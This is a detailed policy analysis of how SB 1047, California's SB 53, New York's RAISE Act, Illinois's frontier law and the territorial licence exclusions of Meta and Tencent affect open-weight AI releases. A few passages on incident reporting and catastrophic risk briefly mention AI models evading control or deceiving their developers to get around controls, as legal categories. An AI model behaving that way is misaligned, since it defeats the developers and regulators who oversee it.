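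Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair in that developers cannot control how people use released weights, but a ransom note is far less serious than a critical harm. The final text also did not require developers to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. It regulated the release decision, which developers do control. A developer could have removed its own model's safeguards, tested what the model could then do, and published the weights unless the model was dangerous enough to make release unreasonable.

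Under the final text of SB 1047, a stranger's misuse of a model would not have been enough to make its developer liable. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties, for example by testing carelessly or releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. The developer's conduct must also have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The developer would not be liable if the criminal could have built something as dangerous without that model.

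Still, a developer could have breached SB 1047 by releasing the weights if a stranger then used them in an attack. The bill had no protection like TRAIGA's against liability for other people's misuse.

Wiener argued that this added little, because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is narrow, since contracts between software developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That reply applies better to disputes with customers than to claims by strangers injured in an attack, and much of the bill dealt with such injuries. But Wiener understated the bill's reach when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, because the final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety.

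Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, made a more detailed case about liability. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, objected to three duties in particular:

- Developers had to protect their models against misuse and modification, although modification is one of the main purposes of open release.
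- They had to make a model's actions traceable to it, which Brooks likened to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.
- They had to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated attackers had spent $10 million modifying it.

Brooks wrote on 23 August, after the last amendments, but described the duties as stricter than they were. The duty to protect against modification covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, though the text did not put that limit on the covered model itself. The traceability duty required reasonable care "to the extent reasonably possible", which might not be much for an open model. No clause required a guarantee about losses, and ordinary fraud would not have counted as a critical harm, however much money it cost.

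Brooks's point about uncertainty is stronger. He wrote that a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant, and only at trial. Meyer and Tsang (2024), two lawyers who did not campaign against the bill, raised a similar concern in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. They thought it might remain unclear when a developer "controls" a published model, and what would count as enough protection against unsafe changes to a model that people are meant to change. They concluded that this uncertainty might hinder the release of powerful open models.

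Opponents who predicted that developers would stop releasing weights disagreed about how soon this would happen. Brooks expected that "few, if any" developers would release open models. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, a coalition conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it a gradual phasing out.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon reach many startups, noting that at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But that threshold applied to computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, so the three models did not meet it. The firm also wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model, when people below the fine-tuning threshold had no duties.

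Understanding AI made a more careful prediction in July, before the August amendments. If a law is ambiguous and some readings would cost a company millions of dollars, the company's lawyers will advise caution. For Meta, that would mean keeping any model above the threshold closed. The market might then split into powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. But Understanding AI also said the bill might have little effect. Computing was getting cheaper and developers were learning to do more with less of it, so they might never need to spend $100 million on training a model.

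Some supporters would not have minded if the bill had stopped some releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." His reasoning holds if developers would have withheld only models that failed a sound safety test. But if they had also withheld safe models because they could not predict a jury's verdict, the public would have lost those models with no gain in safety.

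Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's refusal to release its multimodal models in the EU as a precedent. But Meta kept releasing the models elsewhere, so its refusal does not support the prediction that developers would stop publishing weights altogether.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and said that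 a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Newsom did not mention open source or open weights in his veto message. He may have had open-weight developers' objections in mind, but the message gives no evidence that they decided the outcome. His complaint that the bill left out smaller models runs against these developers' interests, because the bill's high threshold exempted nearly all of them. His preference for considering how a system is used suits them better, since it would put more of the burden on the companies that deploy models.

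Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The state convened a group of experts, including Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop workable safeguards. California's next frontier bill, SB 53, replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with a requirement that developers disclose how they manage risk.

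SB 1047 never took effect, so there are only predictions of how it would have affected open releases. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B while the bill was before the legislature, but that is weak evidence of what Meta would have done with a model above the bill's threshold.

No developer seems to have named a release it would have withheld under SB 1047. Brooks, whose own company published models, wrote about developers in general. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared Meta's withdrawal most. In June, Meta criticised the bill for discouraging "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. After a week of interviews with supporters and critics, Understanding AI concluded only that the bill "could" discourage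 Meta from publishing large models.

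## Licences that exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea

Meta and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, provide the clearest documented cases of developers restricting published weights by place. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models exclude the European Union, and Tencent's licences for many of its Hunyuan models have excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Neither company has linked these exclusions to a US state law, but a developer worried about laws in California or New York could copy the wording. Its effect abroad therefore suggests what it might achieve in those states.

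These exclusions are written in the licences, so anyone can check them, which was not possible with the predictions about SB 1047. Under both licences, the developer still published the weights and withheld only permission to use them in the excluded places.

### Meta's clause in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not offer its future multimodal models in the EU, before it had released any of them. The company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024). That September, the terms for Llama 3.2 barred developers in the EU from using the family's two models that accept images, but allowed them to use its two smaller, text-only models.

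Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with the same exclusion. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the licence's rights from individuals domiciled in the EU (roughly, people whose permanent home is there) and from companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion again covers only multimodal models, but the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, both accept images, so that release included no text-only model that EU developers could use instead.

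The policy exempts end users of a product or service that incorporates the models. Someone in Madrid can therefore use an app built on Llama 4 by a Texas company, which has full rights under the clause. The clause is narrower than people expected in 2024. Axios had reported that Meta's decision could stop companies outside the EU from offering products there that use the models, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* treated this as certain.

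### Why Meta excluded the EU

When Meta complained about unpredictable regulation, it did not name a law. Axios reported that the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and not the AI Act, its general law on AI. In May 2024 Meta had announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said it had sent EU users more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out, and had briefed regulators months earlier but received little feedback. In June it was ordered to pause training on EU data, and regulators then sent it dozens of questions. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* adds that data protection authorities in 11 member states had objected, including the one in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters.

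The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* gives a different explanation for the Llama 4 exclusion. It says Meta attributes the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act. It also calls the restriction new, although Llama 3.2 already had it.

Data protection is the better explanation for the original decision. Axios had spoken to a Meta representative, and the dispute over training data was only weeks old. The AI Act also doesn't explain Meta's choice of models well. The Act puts its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B was well above that threshold, yet Meta offered it in the EU in the same month that it announced it would withhold multimodal models. If Meta had been worried mainly about the AI Act, it would have had more reason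 to withhold its largest model than a smaller one that could read images. This argument is weaker for Llama 4, which was released in April 2025, only four months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models were due to begin.

Data protection does not fully explain the exclusion either. If Meta had broken the GDPR by training on Europeans' posts, withholding the model from European developers would not have undone the violation. Similarly, excluding Illinois users would not resolve the claim that Meta trained on Chicago narrators' voices. The UK has a nearly identical privacy law, yet Meta planned to release its multimodal models there. Meta told Axios that it did not see the same uncertainty in the UK and that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law.

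The EU and the UK had similar rules, but their regulators were applying them differently. Meta may have hoped that excluding the EU would push regulators there to decide faster or more favourably. Its stated reason for the exclusion is good evidence that it was unhappy with EU regulators, but weaker evidence that it could not have released the models there lawfully.

### Tencent's wider exclusion

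Unlike Meta's licence, which restricts who may use a model, Tencent's restricts where people may use it. Tencent's (2025) licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. It grants rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the model only in the rest of the world, which it calls the "Territory". It also forbids people to use or display the model's outputs outside the Territory, so an advertising agency in Singapore could break the licence by showing a generated picture to customers in Seoul.

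The two approaches give different results in several ordinary situations, assuming that the user follows the other terms of each licence:

| Situation | Llama 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas company runs the model in its Berlin office | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A Paris company runs the model on a rented server in Virginia | Forbidden | Unclear, since the server is in the Territory but the company is not |
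| Someone in Madrid uses a Texas company's app built on the model | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A London company runs the model | Allowed | Forbidden |

Tencent applied the exclusion to many kinds of models. The licence for Hunyuan-Large, a language model from November 2024, excluded the EU. A month later, the licence for HunyuanVideo excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea (Tencent, 2024). The licences for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 and 2.1, which generate 3D objects, use the same wording, as does the licence for HunyuanImage 2.1. CyborgPaloma quoted the HunyuanImage licence in a Hugging Face post, *License...?*, and asked Tencent to change it. A forum discussion titled *Available to the world except the European Union* was about the same terms in the licence for HunyuanWorld-Voyager, which generates 3D scenes.

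In 2026 Tencent began to abandon the exclusion. In April it released *Hy3 preview*, an early version of a new language model, still under its own community licence. It released the full Hy3 on 6 July under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limits. On Hy3's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for removing the EU block. Another user explained that the old terms had amounted to a ban on use in the EU, and linked to the licence of an earlier translation model, HY-MT1.5, as an example.

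| Release | Places excluded |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large (November 2024) | EU |
| HunyuanVideo (December 2024) | EU, UK, South Korea |
| Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (January 2025) | EU, UK, South Korea |
| Hunyuan 3D 2.1 (June 2025) | EU, UK, South Korea |
| HunyuanWorld-Voyager (September 2025) | EU, UK, South Korea |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 (September 2025) | EU, UK, South Korea |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (September 2025) | EU, UK, South Korea |
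| HY-MT1.5 | At least the EU |
| Hy3 preview (April 2026) | At least the EU |
| Hy3 (July 2026) | None |
| Hy-MT2, after a change of licence | None |

The new policy does not seem to cover the older models. In a 2026 survey of model licences, the consultancy IntuitionLabs still listed Tencent's current Hunyuan licence as excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea.

### Tencent's unstated reasons

Tencent seems never to have explained the exclusion publicly. The licences give no reason, and no reply from the company appears under CyborgPaloma's request. In the forum discussion of HunyuanWorld-Voyager, one participant from outside Tencent guessed that the EU AI Act was the cause, after trying a tool that lists what developers would have to report.

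The AI Act could explain why Tencent excluded the EU, but not why it also excluded the UK and South Korea. The UK had no comparable law. South Korea's parliament passed an AI law on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after Tencent excluded the country from HunyuanVideo's licence, though Tencent may have expected the law. All three places have strict privacy laws, but so do Brazil and Japan, which Tencent did not exclude.

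Tencent gave its 3D models the same exclusion as its image and video models, which suggests that it was using a standard form instead of assessing each release. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's duties on such models, if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A generator of 3D objects would not normally meet that test.

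Tencent's reasons for dropping the exclusion are a little clearer. Tencent (2026) said that Hy3's licence reflected its "commitment to model openness", but did not mention the earlier exclusion. The same announcement named Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce company, as a partner that would offer Hy3 to businesses. It would have been hard for Tencent to recruit such partners under a licence that forbade use of the model in South Korea.

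Competition probably mattered too. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the geographic limits had hindered adoption. Z.ai's rival model, GLM-5.2, has an MIT licence and can be used commercially "without geographic restrictions", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*.

Users had also complained about the community licence for reasons unrelated to geography. A critic started a discussion titled *You open-sourced my ass* on the Hugging Face page for Hy-MT2, another translation model. The critic objected that companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed Tencent's permission, that nobody could use the model to improve other AI models, and that only Hong Kong courts could hear disputes. Tencent then moved Hy-MT2 to Apache 2.0, which has none of these restrictions. The exclusion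 may therefore have ended as a side effect of Tencent's wish to offer a standard open licence.

The timing is evidence that EU rules did not force Tencent to exclude the EU. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Tencent excluded the EU before that date and dropped the exclusion for Hy3 eleven months after it, when the legal burden was greater.

### Downloads and liability

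Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, but this does not stop people there from downloading the model. The licence lists public pages on GitHub, Hugging Face and two other sites where people can get the files, and does not require those sites to check where visitors are.

The term does discourage some careful users, though people who never read licences would not notice it. Arunderan, in *Hunyuan License?*, asked other users of an image-generation tool whether someone living in the EU could use HunyuanVideo at all, post the results on YouTube or sell them. The model's files were easy to get, but this user hesitated because the legal position was unclear. A company with a legal department would probably be more cautious.

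Tencent's licence also tries to shift liability to users. It describes use outside the Territory as "unlicensed and unauthorized". Users must defend Tencent against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model, and cover its losses. If users break the agreement, Tencent can end it, and they must then delete the model.

These terms may be hard to enforce against users in the excluded places. The licence states in its opening words that it does not apply in the EU, so a user in Lyon could argue that the promise to cover Tencent's losses does not apply there either. Tencent could reply that the user accepted the terms by using the model, but it would then be relying on an agreement that excludes the place where the user accepted it.

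Tencent could instead claim that the user in Lyon had infringed its intellectual property by using the weights without permission. That claim depends on whether the law protects weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that no court has settled this, and think copyright is unlikely to apply because it requires a human author. If they are right, someone who never agreed to the licence may not need Tencent's permission. They add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure users notice them. Requiring users to accept the licence before downloading would strengthen a developer's case that they agreed to it.

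Even if the user's promise were enforceable, it would only shift costs between the user and the developer. Regulators and injured third parties have not signed the licence, so they can still pursue the developer. A law can also void such promises, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

### Whether an exclusion avoids the EU AI Act

A territorial exclusion is mainly useful as evidence that the developer did not offer its model in the EU. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes a company that gives its model away as part of its business. The question is whether a developer has placed a model on the EU market if the files are available there but the licence forbids their use there.

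Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds another developer's model into a product can count as the model's provider, the party that owes the duties under the Act. This happens if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including as part of products meant for the EU market, and the other company sells its product there anyway. A Lyon startup that put HunyuanImage 3.0 into a design app could therefore breach Tencent's licence and also take on Tencent's duties under the Act. It would have to document how Tencent trained the model, which it might have no way of knowing.

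Tencent's wording fits this rule well because it forbids use, distribution and the display of outputs in the EU. The ban on outputs is also useful because the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use their AI systems' outputs there.

Meta's wording fits much less well because it does not exclude the models from products meant for the EU market. Companies based outside the EU can build multimodal Llama models into products and offer them to people in the EU. The Decoder reported that Meta had also put the Llama 4 models into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. If Meta offered those features in the EU, it would be a provider there regardless of the licence terms for other developers. The poor fit is another reason to doubt that Meta designed the clause mainly to avoid the AI Act.

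Even for Tencent, the outcome is uncertain. The Commission's guidelines also list uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. A regulator could argue that a company that really wanted to stay out of the EU would have used Hugging Face's option to block EU users. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and neither Tencent nor Meta appears to have faced a case that tested its exclusion.

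### Open-source status and the Act's exemption

A licence with such an exclusion is not open source under the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open source licences. The definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and a licence that refuses rights to everyone in the EU plainly discriminates. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accuses Meta of misusing the term "open source". A commenter on the article contrasted the "worldwide" rights granted by the Llama 4 licence with the sentence in the use policy that withholds them from the EU.

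Neither company's licence would be open source even without the territorial exclusion, because both also set user limits and forbid many uses. Meta requires special permission for platforms with more than 700 million monthly users. Tencent's limit was 100 million users for HunyuanImage 3.0 and one million for Hunyuan 3D 2.0.

A model that loses open-source status can lose exemptions under the EU's AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts providers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic information about it. Such providers also do not have to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. Exempt providers must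 still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

The Act does not require the Open Source Initiative's approval. *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025) discusses a theory that this was why Meta insisted on calling Llama open source, since the model might then qualify for the exemption on easier terms. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, made qualifying harder. They require a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and they treat limits based on the number of users as disqualifying. Under the guidelines, Llama 4 would not qualify even without its EU clause. Their list of disqualifying terms does not mention territory, but a licence that forbids all use in the EU can hardly meet a requirement to allow use.

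A developer that excludes the EU therefore takes a risk. If the exclusion works, the developer is not a provider in the EU and does not need the exemption. But if a regulator decides that the model was placed on the EU market anyway, the exclusion will probably disqualify the developer, which will then have to produce the full documentation.

A permissive licence may be the safer choice for a model below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Hy3 uses 21 billion of its parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Hy3 would reach the threshold only after about 79 trillion tokens, an unusually large amount of training text. If Tencent used less, Apache 2.0 probably lets it offer Hy3 in the EU with only the copyright policy and the training summary to prepare. Tencent has not given this as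 its reason for the change of licence.

### How common exclusions are, and whether any names a US state

Most widely used open models have permissive licences, which do not allow for territorial exclusions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, such as Meta's Llama licence, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. For 15%, the developer stated no licence.

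The study did not count territorial exclusions, but only the minority of models without permissive licences can have them. Download counts also skew towards older models, so the figures reflect what people were using in January more than what developers were choosing for new releases.

A developer cannot easily keep a permissive licence and add an exclusion in a separate document. Most of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 licence, but Alibaba also publishes a usage policy that forbids certain uses. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring users to accept further terms, and Chae and colleagues conclude that it often overrides such policies. A notice telling Californians not to use an Apache-licensed model would have the same weakness.

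No published model licence appears to exclude a US state. The nearest example is an operating system, MidnightBSD, which excluded California. This absence is weak evidence that developers are content with state AI laws, because the laws most likely to prompt an exclusion are recent. California's SB 1000 is only months old, and New York's amended RAISE Act is not yet in force.

Developers also have less to gain from excluding a US state than from excluding the EU. The EU's rules depend partly on whether a developer supplied a model to the EU market, and a licence can be evidence that it did not. Whether the California and Texas laws apply depends on public access and on use by residents, and a licence term prevents neither. If Meta rewrote its Llama clause to exclude Texas instead of the EU, the exemption for end users would expressly allow Texans to use products built on the model. Tencent's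 stricter wording would at least forbid that use.

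## Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

No published model licence excludes California, New York or Illinois, the three states that have passed frontier laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws includes SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers do not need a state's permission to publish weights, but they must publish information about the model and report serious incidents. Large companies must also write and follow their own safety rules.

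The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, linked this move from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, which he presented as a blueprint for other states.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the California law. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Open weights make some of this checking easier, since any researcher with enough computing power can download the model and test its developer's claims.

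### Which developers the laws cover

The main definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 1047 used the same threshold but also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, which none of the three laws does.

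Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. Only large developers face civil penalties for failing to publish or report what the laws require. A startup could therefore spend heavily on computing to train a frontier model, give the model away, and face no fine for neglecting its lighter duties.

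Many well-known open models fall below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took less than half that many. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Tencent's Hy3 would reach the threshold only after about 790 trillion tokens of training. Tencent easily passes the revenue test, but Hy3 almost certainly does not make the company a frontier developer.

A computing threshold can also miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider the views of the open-source community, among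 others, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

Most people who build on an open model have no duties under these laws. In California and New York, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. SB 1047 would have set the threshold for fine-tuners at less than a third of that amount. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This excludes hosting platforms such as Hugging Face.

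This wording leaves a gap that matters mainly for open weights. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another downloads it and trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but neither company used 10²⁶ itself, so neither seems to be a frontier developer under California or New York law. Illinois's definition is looser about whose computing counts, so a court there might decide differently.

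### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it under all three laws, because they define "deploy" as giving an outside person or company access to the model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A public download allows all four, while a hosted model usually allows only use. None of the laws exempts open weights or adds duties for them.

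Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send weights to outside testers before writing its release report. A public download is unlikely to qualify for this exception, because the developer does not know why people want the weights.

Illinois also exempts access given mainly for researching the model. A release to selected academics, as Meta did with Audiobox, would be more likely to be exempt in Illinois than in California or New York. But the developer makes only one release, so it would still have to comply with the California and New York laws.

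### What a developer must do before release

A hypothetical company with $800 million in revenue plans to publish a frontier model's weights in March 2027. California law already requires it to have a frontier AI framework on its website, and New York's duty begins in January. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy.

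A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Risks from information do not count if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

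The company chooses most of what goes into the framework, but it must then comply with it. The framework therefore constrains a developer of open weights more than its general wording suggests. A company that promises to watch for abuse and cut off abusers can do so on a model it hosts, but if it publishes the weights, it cannot do so for copies that other people run, and breaking its own framework exposes it to a penalty. If its framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, that promise also becomes legally binding. The company can avoid these constraints by promising less, since none of the laws sets a maximum acceptable risk.

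In New York and Illinois, the company must also file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The company must give its names, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years.

The company must publish a transparency report on or before the day it uploads the weights. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Those restrictions would include a territorial exclusion in the licence. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did under its framework.

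A model card, the descriptive page that developers usually publish with a model, can serve as the report if it contains all this. The laws require the developer to publish the report on its own website, so a card that appears only on Hugging Face might not be enough. If the company's revenue were $300 million, it would have to publish only the basic items, not the framework, the risk summaries or the disclosure statements.

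| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | Can a developer do the same thing for all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Yes, by following the earliest date |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Yes |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Yes |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it handles them | As in California | Yes, if detailed enough for New York |
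| Release report | Before or at release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Yes, if machine-readable |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | **No:** separate reports to each state |
| Disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year | **No:** separate filings and payments |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year | **No:** Illinois only |
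| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Not applicable |

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the incident deadlines in the table shorten to 24 hours in all three states, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Lawyers disagree about when Illinois will start requiring release reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start date, while Wilson Sonsini listed only the framework and audits as starting then. The statute supports Wilson Sonsini's reading, because it applies the 2028 date to the framework and audits but not to the report. Either way, a developer releasing a frontier model in 2027 will have to publish such a report for California.

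Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. An independent firm must check whether a large developer has complied with the framework and reporting rules, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also counts an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers as an addition, but California's law already requires one. New York's act has no whistleblower rules.

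Of the three states, only New York exempts academic research by accredited universities, and the exemption covers only universities in New York. A Massachusetts university that trained and published a frontier model would not qualify, although few universities could afford to train one.

Cities and counties are less likely to add rules of their own. California bars them from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's act does neither.

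The similarities between the laws reduce the work needed for an open release. A developer whose weights will reach every state has to plan for all three laws, but one framework and one release report can satisfy most of the requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as one coherent compliance regime. OpenAI has endorsed the same approach under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The remaining differences are mostly in recurring paperwork, which is a small burden for a large company but could annoy one that earns nothing from the model.

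### Duties after the weights are public

Some duties end when the developer publishes a model's weights. The framework must cover how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, so this requirement stops applying once the weights are public. The wording also shows that legislators expected some frontier developers to release weights. The transparency report is due once for each new model, and again only if the developer deploys a substantially modified version. If someone else publishes a modified copy, usually nobody has to report on it.

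Incident reporting fits open weights poorly. The developer will probably hear about an incident only from the police, a journalist or a user. The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and they apply very differently to downloaded copies:

| Incident | How it applies to copies of published weights |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or injury | Seldom, since the licence normally authorises people to download and modify them |
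| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Applies even if a stranger was running the model |
| Loss of control of the model that causes death or injury | Probably applies, though the laws do not specify whose control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Hardly ever, since the developer has no controls over the copies |

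A restrictive licence could make the first kind of incident relevant again. If a licence withheld rights from people in Texas, and someone there modified the weights in a way that led to a death, the modification would be unauthorised and the developer might have to report it. Apache 2.0 would authorise the same modification.

The laws also leave unclear how much a model can change before it no longer counts as the developer's. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but none of the three laws mentions derivative models, which SB 1047 expressly covered. An attack using an exact copy would presumably have to be reported. It is less clear whether the requirement covers an attack using a version that someone else had retrained for months, though a cautious developer would report it anyway.

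Developers that release weights can still meet the reporting duty, unlike the apparent requirement in early drafts of SB 1047 that they be able to shut down other people's copies. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting at the latest when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. None of the laws requires a developer to monitor downloaded copies, so a developer that never hears of an incident has not broken the deadline. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but for published weights it might offer little more than an address where people can report them. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to each state.

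The states will therefore learn less about open models than about hosted ones. This weakens the evidence-gathering that Ziosi and colleagues see as the purpose of SB 53, but it gives developers little reason to keep their weights private. If anything, a developer that publishes its weights has fewer incidents to find and report.

Other duties continue for as long as the company remains a large frontier developer. It must review its framework every year, send the states regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of frontier models, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The last duty could be a problem for a developer that advertises its model's refusals to help with weapons. If researchers later show that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals, the developer may have a defence that its original statement was reasonable and made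 in good faith, but repeating the statement unchanged would be riskier.

For the disclosure statements, it is unclear when a developer of open weights stops deploying a model. A host can stop by closing its service in New York and Illinois. A developer of open weights can delete its files, but other people in those states may still run copies. Because the developer no longer makes the model available itself, it has a good argument that it need not renew the statement for that model. If a state disagreed, the penalty would be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Illinois also requires the developer to keep an unredacted audit report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years". The start of those five years is hard to determine for published weights, though keeping a document indefinitely is not much of a burden.

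A startup that runs a downloaded model should not face the daily penalty under these sections unless it is a large frontier developer. In both New York and Illinois, the penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines, without a current filing. Running a downloaded model counts as operating it, but the penalty covers only filings that the section requires, and the section requires them only from large frontier developers.

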